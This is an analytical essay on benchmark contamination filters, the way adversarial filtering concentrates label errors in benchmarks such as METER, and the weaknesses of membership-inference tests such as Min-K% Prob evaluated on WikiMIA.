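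None of those 190 correct answers can have come from remembering a case file, so the models must have guessed or worked out the answers from the wording of the questions and their options. Moharir and colleagues call such questions guessable from prior knowledge, though they call the procedure a contamination filter. They told the models to abstain when unsure, which should have reduced the guessing, but the models abstained on only 15% to 20% of the questions left after filtering. A benchmark built on Wikipedia could therefore lose a tenth of its items to such a filter even if the models remembered nothing about the articles.

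The opposite case is a set of films that people have discussed online for decades. For *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films*, Bamman, Chang and colleagues (2026) watched 61 films in full and wrote 779 four-option questions about them. They gave three models the questions with each film's title and year, but no video or dialogue, and told them to answer from their knowledge of the film. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 39.4% correctly, Claude Opus 4.7 40.7% and GPT-5.5 38.8%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

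These scores don't mean that the models knew 40% of the answers. If a model knows a share *k* and guesses the rest among four options, its expected score is

score = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4.

A score of 40% then gives *k* = 20%. Bamman and colleagues likewise removed questions only until the models' scores fell to about 25%, rather than dropping every question that a model got right. This took 151 questions, or 19.4% of the pool, which is almost exactly the share that the formula suggests the models could answer without guessing. The 151 probably include some lucky guesses and miss some questions that weren't guesses, but the total is about right. Without being given the film, five other models then scored between 20.4% and 26.6% on the remaining questions, so the filter also worked for models that weren't used to build it.

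The models did better on questions about symbolism and how a film represents social groups, which critics often discuss, than on questions about specific images. This suggests that filtering a benchmark built on Wikipedia and news would mostly remove questions about widely discussed causes and leave those about incidental details, such as why a band missed one concert.

*Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) applies the strictest rule, in a benchmark on French tax law. Its questions ask for figures that applied on a given date and have since changed. France's standard corporate tax rate, for example, was 33⅓% in 2018 and is now 25%, though the benchmark uses more obscure figures. The researchers dropped a question if any of eleven models gave the correct figure in any of four attempts. That is effectively about 26 attempts per question rather than 44, because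 six of the models ran on settings that make them repeat the same answer. The rule is workable only because the models have to produce an exact number, which they will rarely guess by luck.

### How often luck removes an item

METER's questions have five options, so a model that picks at random is right with probability 0.2. If two models guess independently, both are right with probability 0.2² = 0.04. For at least two of three models, one adds the chance of exactly two correct guesses to the chance of three:

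3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104.

The table applies several rules to METER's 4,145 cause-and-effect questions, on the assumption that no model knows anything about them.

| An item goes if | Chance of losing an unseen item | Items lost out of 4,145 |
|---|---|---|
| all three of three models are right | 0.8% | 33 |
| both of two models are right | 4.0% | 166 |
| at least two of three models are right | 10.4% | 431 |
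| any of three models is right | 48.8% | 2,023 |

The tax benchmark's rule would be useless here, because with 26 independent guesses at five options, it would remove about 99.7% of unseen items. Adding models to a filter therefore makes it stricter or more lenient depending on how many of them have to be right. Removing an item only when both of two models are right discards few items because of lucky guesses, but it also keeps every item that only one of the two has memorized.

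Real models often choose the same option, perhaps because it is the most detailed or the others sound odd, so their guesses aren't independent. If all the models always chose the same option and were right a fifth of the time, luck would remove 20% of items under every rule in the table. RECON's filter removed 11.8% of its questions, more than random guessing would explain. Independent guessing under the two-of-three rule would have removed 7.4% if every question had been single-choice with six options, and most were in formats that are usually harder to guess, such as selecting several options or writing a free answer.

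If a model answers Yes to an unfamiliar pair with probability *q*, the pair survives METER's actual filter of three models with probability (1 − *q*)³, assuming the models are independent. If *q* is 37%, a quarter of the pairs survive, which is about the share METER seems to have kept after all its checks. If *q* is 50%, one in eight survives. SCOP used two models, so *q* would have to be about 55% to remove 80% of the questions. These values of *q* are only illustrative, but they are not absurd for events that an annotator has already judged to be cause and effect, so a high removal rate is weak evidence that the models had memorised the texts.

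### What a Yes shows

The simplest explanation for a Yes is that the model used common sense, as with the impact and destruction of the crashed aircraft. Dropping such a pair may be reasonable for a benchmark whose answers should depend on the passage, but counting it as contaminated would be wrong.

The descriptions could also give the answer away. When Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the trigger words, it was given the passage and told that one event caused the other. It was also told to leave causes and effects out of the descriptions, and the annotators checked the results, but some wording could still hint at the link.

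A model can answer Yes and still have the direction of causation wrong. The prompt's question is whether a causal relationship exists between the events, so a model that treats the missed concert as the cause of the permit trouble should also answer Yes. One of the wrong options in each METER question reverses cause and effect, and that model might well choose it.

Memory is the most convincing explanation for a correct answer when general knowledge would not suggest it. If a model picks permits over illness, a cancelled flight and a broken van for a band it can identify, it may still have guessed. Luck becomes a less likely explanation with each similar success, so establishing memory takes a score well above chance on many such items. The film benchmark is a good example, although some of the 15 points above chance may reflect familiarity with how Hollywood films usually go.

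### What a No shows

The item about Hervé is among the examples that Xiao and colleagues print from their finished test, so Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o must both have failed to confirm the 1050s date. The passage comes from Wikipedia, and SQuAD had been online for years when Meta and OpenAI trained these models, so both had almost certainly seen it. A "No" answer shows at most that the model did not retrieve the fact when asked in that way.

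METER's descriptions make retrieval harder than necessary, because the instructions for expanding a trigger call for a minimal event without extra background. "The aircraft was destroyed" could refer to hundreds of accidents, so a model that has memorised the report on one of them can't identify which one is meant. WikiWhy's pairs are easier to identify because its questions had to make sense alone. The same filter is therefore probably a better test of memory for WikiWhy than for the datasets that mark only trigger words. Bamman and colleagues dealt with this problem by giving the film's title and year, and METER could have given the article's title.

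The passage itself is an even better cue, because a language model predicts text from the text before it. An original paragraph, with its names, dates and phrasing, is much more likely to bring back the rest of an article than two paraphrased events are. A model may fail the filter's question and then, when given the passage during the test, use memorised information from other parts of the article or from retellings. Closed-book filters cannot detect this because they withhold the passage.

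A model can also fail a question on one attempt and answer it correctly on another. Cymbler and colleagues kept only questions that all eleven models had failed four times. When they asked the 209 remaining questions again, still without legal text, at least one model gave the correct figure for 37 of them, or 17.7%. GPT-5.5 alone did so for 25. One of the models was added after the filtering, but it got only about 1% of the questions right, so it explains very few of these cases.

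The researchers attribute the change to random variation and to models reconstructing figures, reasoning that a memorised figure would have appeared in all four earlier attempts. That holds only for figures a model recalls reliably. If a model recalls a figure in one attempt out of ten, it has a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of failing all four times, so the question will usually pass the filter. Such unreliable recall is probably common for facts from news stories and minor Wikipedia articles, which may appear only a few times in a model's training data.

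Sometimes the annotators marked a pair as causal when it is not. "No" is then the right answer, and METER's filter keeps the mislabeled pair.

### Judging a pair and answering a question

In their discussion of limitations, Li and colleagues describe their filter as removing samples "that models can solve without context". The filter had models judge whether two events were linked, whereas METER's questions require choosing among five options. A model can succeed at either task while failing the other, so the filter doesn't strictly test whether models can solve METER's questions without context.

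A model that knows nothing about Godflesh's tour, and so answers No to the pair, could still pick permits by elimination when given the finished question. The item would pass METER's filter even though the model can answer it without the passage. Another model might answer Yes to the pair but then choose the broken drum machine, which also sounds like a good reason to miss a concert. The filter would remove this pair even though the model can't answer the question.

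The filter also provides little evidence about the other two questions on each passage, which concern a new action and a changed past. Gemini wrote them after the filtering, so no model had to attempt them without the passage before they entered the benchmark. Models also seem to use the passage least on these questions. Blocking Qwen3-4B's links from the passage to the options lowered its accuracy by 25 points on cause-and-effect questions but left it at about 53% on questions about new actions. Li and colleagues conclude that the model relies on its own knowledge for such questions. A closed-book test would show how much of that 53% it can achieve without the passage.

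Such a test would cost little to run. One could give each model all 12,435 finished METER questions with their five options and the title of the source article, but without the passage, and compare the scores with the 20% expected from guessing. The formula for the film questions works here too, with a fifth in place of a quarter. A score of 36%, for example, would mean that the model knew or could work out about 20% of the answers. Separating memory from general knowledge would still require a comparison with questions about events the model cannot have read about.

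## What removing the answerable questions does to a benchmark

METER's filter keeps a pair marked as causal only when all three models answer that there is no causal link, so it disproportionately keeps pairs that annotators marked wrongly. Filtering can therefore make a benchmark less accurate even as it removes items that models could answer from memory.

### How a filter concentrates label errors

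Suppose that a share *e* of the pairs in the pool are label errors. Let *a* be the chance that a wrongly marked pair survives the filter, and *b* the chance that a correctly marked pair survives. Then *ea* of the pool survives as errors and (1 − *e*)*b* survives as sound pairs, so

share of errors among the survivors = *ea* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)*b*).

Suppose 5% of a pool of 10,000 pairs are wrong, and the filter keeps 80% of the wrong pairs and 8% of the right ones. It removes 100 wrong pairs and 8,740 right ones, leaving 400 wrong and 760 right, so 34% of the remaining pairs are wrong. If human checkers then catch 80% of the wrong pairs and discard nothing else, 80 of the 840 pairs left are wrong, or 9.5%, which is nearly twice the original rate.

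Nobody has measured these quantities for METER, and the result depends heavily on them. The table keeps the initial error rate at 5% and varies the other two.

| Wrong pairs that survive (*a*) | Right pairs that survive (*b*) | Errors after the filter | Errors after human checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8% | 34% | 9.5% |
| 80% | 25% | 14% | 3.3% |
| 40% | 8% | 21% | 5.0% |
| 40% | 25% | 8% | 1.7% |

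The rows with *b* at 25% better match the estimate that METER's checks removed about three quarters of the eligible pairs. The value of *a* depends on the kind of mistake. If the annotators linked two events that merely occur in the same article, the models will probably answer No. If one event is a person's reason for believing in the other, the two are so closely connected that a model may well answer Yes. The filter would lower the error rate only if *a* were smaller than *b*, meaning that models answered Yes more often for the wrong pairs than for the right ones. Without the filter, the same human checks would have lowered the error rate from 5% to about 1%.

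Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect on photographs, using the same formula in different notation. Two teams have relabelled the 50,000 validation images in ImageNet, a large set of labelled images, so the errors are largely known. Guo kept only the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers tested got wrong, which is how some makers of hard benchmarks choose their material. Of those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. The formula implies that about 21% of the wrong labels survived and 1.7% of the correct ones, a ratio of roughly twelve to one. Such a filter is meant to find correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no model recognises, but only 11% of the surviving images were of this kind.

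A low error rate before filtering does little to prevent a high one afterwards. In CIFAR-10, another image collection, only 0.8% of the labels are wrong, but about half of the 13 to 36 images left by the strictest filters were mislabelled. On ImageNet, the error rate rose by a factor of about 1.4 each time a stricter filter halved the number of remaining images. If the same held for causal pairs, a filter that kept a quarter of them would double the error rate, from 5% to about 10%. That falls between the two rows of the table with *b* at 25%, though there is no particular reason to expect text to follow the same curve as photographs.

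Filtered benchmarks don't always end up with more errors. In a sample from ImageNet-A, a set of images that a classifier had mislabeled, Guo found 10% wrong labels, no more than in ImageNet. AdVQA consists of questions that people wrote about pictures to fool a model, and its answers are disputed less often than those of an ordinary set (10.5% against 19.2%). People had selected clear images for ImageNet-A and removed invalid questions from AdVQA, which may explain these results. Guo suggested this explanation for AdVQA only after seeing the result, but it is plausible. If it is right, the error rate of a filtered benchmark depends heavily on the quality of the human checks.

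Annotators checked METER's items at several stages. The three who reviewed the surviving pairs agreed closely, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.78 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). However, they were checking the event descriptions, and Li and colleagues don't mention asking them to judge again whether one event had caused the other. Annotators later edited and filtered the finished questions, with kappas of 0.71 and 0.75, and at that stage the marked answer had to be accurate and grounded in the passage. Kappa measures only whether people agree, so it rises even if all the annotators misread a sentence in the same way.

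### An item about Aimery of Cyprus

One item that Li and colleagues print as a representative sample has such an error. Its passage, about Cyprus in 1196, begins with two envoys of Emperor Henry VI landing in April or May. Aimery, the island's ruler, "may have adopted the title of king around that time, because" Pope Celestine already called him king in a letter of December 1196.

The letter is the historian's evidence for the date. It can't be the cause of the event, because the Pope wrote it seven or eight months later. People often use "because" to introduce evidence, as in "it must have rained, because the street is wet". The pterosaur's snout in WikiWhy is a similar case, and the Aimery pair may come from the same dataset, since WikiWhy searched Wikipedia for the word "because".

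The question is why Aimery adopted the title around April or May, and the marked answer is the December letter. Another option, that Aimery's assumption of the title led the Pope to call him king, has the events in the right order but doesn't explain why he took the title. The arrival of the envoys would be a better guess, but it isn't among the options. A model that uses the dates has some reason to choose the option with the right order, but only the December letter earns the point, and a model can find it by copying what follows the word "because".

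One item isn't enough to estimate an error rate, and this one could be a rare mistake among 4,145. The dataset is public, so anyone could estimate the rate by carefully reading a random sample. If the true rate were 9.5%, a sample of 300 items would be enough to estimate it to within about three percentage points.

METER's human scores are only partly reassuring. Five students answered the questions for 100 random passages and chose the marked answer to 95.8% of the cause-and-effect questions, so few items can have a marked answer that looks wrong to an ordinary reader. But the students had to choose one of five options, and most readers would probably settle for the papal letter too, so the score could be high even if there are many errors of this kind.

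A wrong pair can also spoil the other questions about its passage, because Gemini wrote them from the same pair after the filtering. The counterfactual question about Aimery is what would have happened if the Pope had addressed him only as "Lord of Cyprus" in December. The marked answer is that Aimery would have had to offer the new Catholic archdiocese greater concessions, but nothing in the passage suggests that he had offered any. If 9.5% of METER's pairs were wrong, almost 1,200 questions would be built on nearly 400 wrong pairs.

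Such errors probably don't explain much of the models' drop on the harder questions. The students still chose the marked answer to 91.0% of the counterfactual questions, while Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 93.5% to 73.1%. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because the filter selected pairs whose link was hard to see without the passage, and nobody ran a second filter on the intervention and counterfactual questions.

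Even a few wrong answers in the key matter when models score near the maximum. Gemini 3 Pro missed 6.5% of the cause-and-effect questions. If 3% of the marked answers were wrong and the model rejected all of them, almost half of its apparent mistakes would be correct. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) cites an earlier finding that label errors can lead people to choose the weaker of two models.

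### The dispute over adversarial filtering

Researchers were selecting items that models get wrong before METER. They call this adversarial filtering when the purpose is to make a benchmark harder, and they call the model whose errors determine the selection the adversary. METER was meant to remove remembered pairs, but it selects items in much the same way, so the arguments about adversarial filtering apply to it too.

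Sakaguchi and colleagues introduced a well-known version, AFLite, in 2020. It removes examples that simple classifiers can get right from patterns in the data. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, adapted it to test sets:

1. Train the adversary briefly on a small part of the training data, then use it to turn the other training examples and all the test examples into vectors.
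2. Split the training examples at random many times. Each time, train a simple classifier on some of the vectors and have it predict the answers to the remaining examples and to the whole test set.
3. Remove each test example that at least a set share of these classifiers answer correctly, and remove the most predictable training examples as well.
4. Repeat with what is left until a round removes few training examples.

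They ran this with 18 models as the adversary. One of their four datasets was MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full test set. On the examples that remained after filtering with the strongest adversary, no model scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

Removing answerable questions is attractive mainly because it makes a benchmark harder for every model, including those not used in the filtering, and because researchers can repeat it as models improve. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) describes a related approach, in which people write new examples to fool a model. These writers were creative at finding weaknesses, but the method needed an extra step to verify their examples.

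Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agreed that models had outgrown the existing benchmarks, but argued that collecting examples on which models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient to create a useful benchmark". A filter removes whatever the model used for filtering already does well, even if the task requires it. A test of reading should include easy sentences, because a new model might fail on them.

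METER loses ordinary causes this way. The crashed aircraft's impact and destruction are the kind of pair that a model calls causal without reading the passage. Incidental causes, such as permit trouble, are more likely to remain, as are pairs that are not causal. But the hospital report that Li and colleagues use to introduce their subject is full of ordinary causes, such as a blocked artery that starves the heart of blood. A model's score on METER is therefore a poor estimate of how often it would read such a report correctly. The selection might even reward models for distrusting obvious explanations, which would be harmful in a hospital.

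Bowman and Dahl also worried that filtering rewards a model for being different from the adversary, even if it is no better. A new model can outscore the adversary just by making different mistakes, because the filter has removed the examples that the adversary got right and the new model would get wrong. They suggested that a developer could exploit this by training on data that the adversary had never seen.

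Phang and colleagues found something close to this. When a tested model and the adversary came from the same pretrained model, the tested model's rank never rose, and for all but the weakest models it fell by several places. The order of the other models also changed from one adversary to the next. Some of this is noise, since models scoring near chance will change places by luck.

Phang and colleagues also examined the labels in the two sentence datasets, which record five annotators' votes. Annotators had agreed less about the examples that survived stronger adversaries. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. METER's boxing item is similarly ambiguous, because both the marked answer and Gemini 3 Flash's answer are reasonable. The marked answer is that Thompson could not recover from being knocked down. Gemini 3 Flash answered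 that the referee stopped the fight because, during the standing count, he judged Thompson unfit to continue.

### Testing the models that did the filtering

GPT-5 is one of METER's three filter models and also one of the models that METER tests. METER removes every pair that GPT-5 called causal without the passage. This puts GPT-5 at a disadvantage compared with a model from an unrelated developer. Pairs that the other model can correctly call causal without the passage are removed only if at least one of the three filter models also called them causal.

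The disadvantage is probably smaller than in the AFLite experiments, where the filter and the test used the same task. In METER, models don't see the passage during filtering but do during testing, and a model that can read the passage has less need to rely on its prior beliefs. GPT-5 scored 93.0% on the cause-and-effect questions and Gemini 3 Pro scored 93.5%, too small a difference on 4,145 questions to be evidence either way. Gemini 3 Pro isn't an independent comparison, because its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also part of the filter. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote most of the questions and wrong options as well, which might help or hurt a related model.

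The overlap distorts results much more when researchers also use the filter models to measure what remains answerable without the documents. After filtering RECON, Moharir and colleagues tested the same three models on the remaining 1,414 questions, again without the case files. They report a floor of 5.7% accuracy but acknowledge that it is too low, because these are the questions those models had mostly failed. Measuring how many answerable questions remain requires a model that was not used for filtering, and the film benchmark was checked with one.

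### Filters go out of date

A filter removes only the questions that the models used for filtering can answer, so other models may still answer some of the rest from memory. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark from the software company Databricks, asks for figures from nearly a century of US Treasury Bulletins. Databricks dropped the questions that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 could answer without the documents, and was surprised by how many historical statistics the models had memorised. One was the average interest rate that bond yields in December 1995 implied for a particular future period. The filter left 246 questions, but by the time the paper appeared in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could answer some of them from memory.

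The loss was small at that point. On the 133 questions that form the main test, every model scored under 3% without documents, or at most three questions. But those 133 exclude the easier questions, which every agent of the time had answered correctly with the documents, and newly memorised figures might be more common among them. The strict scoring also hides partial knowledge. When *OfficeQA Pro* accepted any figure within 5% of the right one, the scores rose to between 17% and 24%. In METER a model only has to pick one of five options, so such vague memories could be enough for a correct answer.

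METER's filter used three models from 2025, and newer ones may be able to answer from memory why Godflesh missed a concert even if none of those three could. Rerunning the filter with the latest models would remove such pairs but further increase the share of mislabeled items. If 9.5% of the items were mislabeled and a new filter kept 80% of these and half of the correctly labeled ones, the error rate would rise to 14%. If someone refiltered a benchmark every year without checking the labels, most of the remaining items could eventually be mislabeled.

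### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to save the removed items and report scores on them too. Suppose a filter removed three quarters of the pairs, and a model given the passages scores 99% on questions from the removed pairs and 93.5% on questions from the kept pairs. Its accuracy on the original mixture is then 0.75 × 99% + 0.25 × 93.5% ≈ 97.6%, which is a better guide to how it handles ordinary articles. The gap between the two scores would reflect memory, but also the odder causes and more frequent label errors among the kept pairs. For METER, someone would first have to write questions for the removed pairs.

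Benchmark makers can also measure how strongly their filter selects errors. Guo recommends running the filter on a dataset whose errors are known and reporting how many survive. For causal pairs, one could add to the pool a few hundred pairs that experts have judged non-causal and a few hundred that they have confirmed as causal. The shares of each group that pass the filter are direct estimates of *a* and *b*.

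To avoid penalising a tested model, the filter should use models that will not appear in the results. This is difficult when only the strongest models know enough to filter well, because those are the models everyone wants to test. Phang and colleagues suggest combining a varied group of adversaries, which may spread the disadvantage but requires running more models and doesn't solve the problem of contested labels. If the METER team kept each model's answers, it could restore the pairs that only GPT-5 had called causal and check whether GPT-5's rank changes. This would need no new filtering, but the team would have to write questions for the restored pairs.

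Removing answerable questions does not correct wrong labels. To find those, people should reread each passage and judge whether one event caused the other before they see the marked answer. Guo's results suggest that a benchmark can stay hard after its labels are checked. On 5,735 images that most of the original classifiers had failed, 36 other models scored 22%. On the 444 of these images where both relabellings confirmed the label and found no other object, the same models scored 44%. Wrong and ambiguous labels therefore accounted for part of the apparent difficulty, but the models still failed on more than half of the verified images.

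Checking every item may be impractical, so some projects start with items where models' answers look suspicious. Reviewers for *OfficeQA Pro* examined the questions on which AI agents disagreed. They corrected the answer key if it was wrong and reworded the question if a different answer was equally valid. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses patterns in many models' answers to choose questions for expert review. In psychometrics, the study of tests, it is a standard warning sign when weak candidates answer a question correctly more often than strong ones. The Aimery item could show that pattern if better models pay more attention to the dates.

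Checking only the answers that models get wrong misses the points they earn by agreeing with a wrong label. When Guo added the correct labels to the accepted answers for part of ImageNet-Hard, another set of images that a model had failed, the best model gained 8.0 points. When only the correct labels counted, it gained 1.0 point, because it also lost credit for matching wrong ones. Models are also unreliable substitutes for human checkers. Two language models acting as judges found 68% of the wrong labels among filtered ImageNet images, but only one of the 14 that a person found in the sample from ImageNet-A.

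A full human check of METER would be feasible. At two minutes per passage, two annotators could reread all 4,145 passages in about 140 hours each.

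## Testing from a model's outputs whether it was trained on a text

Membership inference estimates from a model's outputs whether a text was in its training data. Privacy researchers developed it to test whether someone could use a model to find out whose records it was trained on, which is why they call the tests attacks. Benchmark makers have adopted it because it seems to detect exposure to a text without requiring access to the training data.

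### The least expected words in a text

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, based on the tokens before it. A token's log-probability is the natural logarithm of this probability. It is 0 for a probability of 1, −0.69 for one half, and −6.91 for one in a thousand. A model should give higher probabilities to the tokens in a text it trained on, so their log-probabilities should be closer to zero.

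The simplest test averages the log-probabilities of all tokens. It often mistakes plain, predictable text for training text, because any model can predict a stock phrase. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed looking only at the least expected tokens. They reasoned that an unseen text usually contains a few words the model considers very unlikely, and that a text from training contains fewer. Their test, Min-K% Prob, has four steps:

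1. Compute the log-probability of every token in the text.
2. Pick out the K% of tokens with the lowest values.
3. Average those values.
4. Call the text seen if the average is above a threshold.

In symbols, with E for the number of tokens picked out,

Min-K% Prob(x) = (1/E) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where the sum covers only those E tokens. Shi and colleagues tried values of K from 10 to 50 on one model and settled on 20.

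The example below uses the first ten words of the Godflesh sentence, which continues a text about the band. The probabilities are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Token | Probability (log) without the article in training | Probability (log) with it |
|---|---|---|
| Godflesh | 0.3 (−1.20) | 0.3 (−1.20) |
| missed | 0.01 (−4.61) | 0.05 (−3.00) |
| the | 0.5 (−0.69) | 0.6 (−0.51) |
| first | 0.1 (−2.30) | 0.2 (−1.61) |
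| concert | 0.05 (−3.00) | 0.2 (−1.61) |
| due | 0.1 (−2.30) | 0.3 (−1.20) |
| to | 0.99 (−0.01) | 0.99 (−0.01) |
| permit | 0.001 (−6.91) | 0.1 (−2.30) |
| issues | 0.3 (−1.20) | 0.6 (−0.51) |
| though | 0.02 (−3.91) | 0.15 (−1.90) |

With K at 20, the test uses two of the ten tokens, which for both models are "missed" and "permit". The model trained without the article scores (−4.61 − 6.91)/2 = −5.76, and the model trained with it scores (−3.00 − 2.30)/2 = −2.65. A high score is one near zero, so a threshold of −4 would classify both correctly. The averages over all ten tokens are much closer together, at −2.61 and −1.39. The threshold has to be set using texts whose training status is already known.

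### WikiMIA

To measure how well the test works, Shi and colleagues built WikiMIA from Wikipedia pages about events. It has 394 pages created before 2017, which the models had probably trained on, and 394 about events after the start of 2023, which the models could not have seen. They cut the pages to lengths of 32 to 256 tokens and also had ChatGPT paraphrase them.

Min-K% Prob had an average AUC of 0.72 over five models, against 0.67 for the average of all tokens, and it did better on longer texts and larger models. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Even at face value, 0.72 is too low for deciding which items to remove, because the test would put more than a quarter of such pairs in the wrong order.

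In a second experiment, which avoided the split by date, Shi and colleagues added 200 items from each of several benchmarks to a corpus of 27 million tokens and trained LLaMA 7B on it. They then compared those items with 200 others from the same benchmarks, and the average AUC was 0.86. But pretraining corpora hold trillions of tokens, and a benchmark item stands out from ordinary web text. The researchers also tested news articles added to other news articles, which is more like the case of a METER passage in a web crawl. There, detection became harder as the corpus grew.

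### A reversed reading in CausalProbe-2024

Chi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, generated the questions in their benchmark, CausalProbe-2024, from news articles published in early 2024. They argue from the dates that the models they tested had not seen the articles, and they used Min-K% Prob to "doubly guarantee" this. The figures below are average negative log-likelihoods (log-probabilities with the minus sign removed) for Llama 3 8B.

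| Benchmark | Lowest 10% of tokens | Lowest 20% | Lowest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (2011) | 16.64 | 12.21 | 10.32 |
| e-CARE (2022) | 14.48 | 12.98 | 10.89 |
| CausalNet (2024, written by ChatGPT) | 11.3 | 9.45 | 8.00 |
| CausalProbe, hard version | 9.70 | 7.77 | 6.49 |
| CausalProbe, easy version | 9.03 | 7.29 | 5.69 |

Chi and colleagues write in their caption that "a smaller value indicates better freshness", so they conclude that CausalProbe is the least familiar. Shi and colleagues' rule implies the opposite, because a higher Min-K% score indicates training text. The easy version of CausalProbe has a negative log-likelihood of 9.03, which is a Min-K% score of −9.03, while COPA's 16.64 is a lower score of −16.64. Llama 3 gave the least expected words in the easy version a typical probability of about 1 in 8,000, and those in COPA about 1 in 17 million.

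The appendix has the same reversal. Chi and colleagues first correctly repeat the original assumption that unseen text contains more improbable words. They then give the formula for the average log-probability and conclude that a text scoring above the threshold was not in the training data, which contradicts that assumption.

A change of sign may have caused the confusion. Some researchers define the score as the negative log-likelihood, so that a text above the threshold is the unseen one. Under that definition, the rule in the appendix would be right, but it would contradict the caption, because the two oldest benchmarks, COPA and e-CARE, have the largest values. The figures therefore support the opposite conclusion under either definition. The paper does not correct the caption or the rule.

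A test that rates CausalProbe's 2024 articles as more familiar to Llama 3 than COPA is probably measuring something other than exposure. Chi and colleagues report that Llama 3's training data ends in March 2023, before those articles were published, while COPA had been online for more than a decade. Several other factors could explain the result.

Item length can affect a Min-K% Prob score. A COPA item is a one-sentence premise with two short alternatives, so a tenth of its tokens is only two or three, some of them near the start, where the model has little context for predicting them. CausalProbe items come with a paragraph of context. If the scored text included that paragraph, the names and events in the question would already have appeared, and the model could predict them easily. GPT-3.5 also wrote the CausalProbe questions, and text from one language model tends to be predictable to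 others. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Min-K% Prob tends to mistake unseen text made of common words for training text.

The table therefore provides little evidence either way, and the case for CausalProbe's freshness depends on its dates. A more informative test would compare CausalProbe with questions of the same length and format that the same model generated from older articles by the same publishers. Even that would compare texts from different years, which is a serious problem for the method in general.

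### Why splitting by date flatters the tests

WikiMIA's unseen pages cover later events than its seen pages, with new names and vocabulary. A model may assign them lower probability for that reason alone.

Duan, Suri and colleagues separated the two explanations in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). They used Pythia, a family of open models trained on The Pile, a dataset with a test portion set aside before training. When both the seen and the unseen Wikipedia texts came from The Pile, the AUC of Min-K% Prob was between 0.49 and 0.52, depending on model size. When they replaced the unseen texts with Wikipedia articles created from August 2023 onwards, the AUC rose to between 0.65 and 0.72. The models and the type of seen text were the same, so the later articles must account for the improvement.

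One reason is that the model had been trained on many of the phrases in the set-aside Wikipedia texts, though not on the texts themselves. On average, more than 30% of the seven-word sequences in those texts also occurred somewhere in the training data, compared with 13.9% for the later articles.

*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) applied Min-K% Prob to two sets of Wikipedia texts that Pythia had not trained on, one from the held-out portion of The Pile and one from after 2023. A valid membership test should find no difference between them. Min-K% Prob labelled the older set as seen with an AUC of 0.7, about the same as its result on WikiMIA.

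A classifier can distinguish seen from unseen texts without using the model at all. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, trained one on the words in 80% of WikiMIA and tested it on the rest. With the threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 5% of unseen texts, it identified 94.7% of the seen ones, compared with 43.2% for the best published test, which did use a model. Searching each text for dates after 2022 identified 52.3%. Methods that didn't use the model also beat the best published tests on seven other datasets that researchers had used to evaluate such tests, including one that compared scientific papers from neighbouring months. In that dataset, papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a formatting term from one conference.

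This may also explain an odd result in the original study. Paraphrasing the WikiMIA pages lowered the AUC of Min-K% Prob by at most 0.02 for any of the five models. If the test were detecting memory of exact wording, paraphrasing should have lowered it more. Duan and colleagues found that small edits do matter when the texts come from the same period. After they replaced one random token in a training text, a test based on average log-probability no longer flagged it, even with a threshold that flagged 10% of genuinely unseen texts. But a paraphrase keeps the subject and the year, which may be most of what the test detected on WikiMIA.

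This sensitivity to edits is a problem for Wikipedia benchmarks. If editors have changed a few words in the Godflesh article since an annotator copied it, the test could classify the METER passage as unseen even though the model was trained on the edited version, which tells the same story.

### Fairer comparisons in 2026

Researchers still use WikiMIA despite these findings. *Gap-K%* (2026), for example, tests a new method on it. A newer version, WikiMIA-24, moves the later cutoff forward but keeps the design, so it probably has the same flaw, as *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) points out.

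*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws matching sets of seen and unseen texts from an open model's training data. Developers shuffle this data before training, and some publish the order and save copies of the model along the way. Texts before and after a saved copy in that order come from the same mixture, but the copy has trained only on the earlier ones. Classifiers that used only the text scored between 0.490 and 0.505 at separating the two sets, so the sets were alike. None of the six membership tests did significantly better than chance on Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

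*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) used an automated search to match seen and unseen texts for wording and, where possible, for date and quality. It also tested larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters. Less than 20% of the 13-token runs in each unseen text occurred in the training data. This limit makes the task a little easier than it would be with unseen texts picked at random. The best of the 18 tests, with an average AUC of 0.68, was one of the oldest and simplest. It compares the probability the model assigns to a text with how far a standard program can compress that text. Min-K% Prob averaged 0.66 overall but only 0.57 on pretraining text.

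The high averages came from mathematics exercises. The better tests averaged 0.88 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 0.62 on general web pages and 0.50 on scientific papers. Nobody knows how well the tests would do on METER's questions if those had leaked. The questions' fixed templates make them a little like mathematics exercises, but the passages are ordinary prose. The researchers had to leave out Wikipedia because they could find no unseen Wikipedia text from a matching source.

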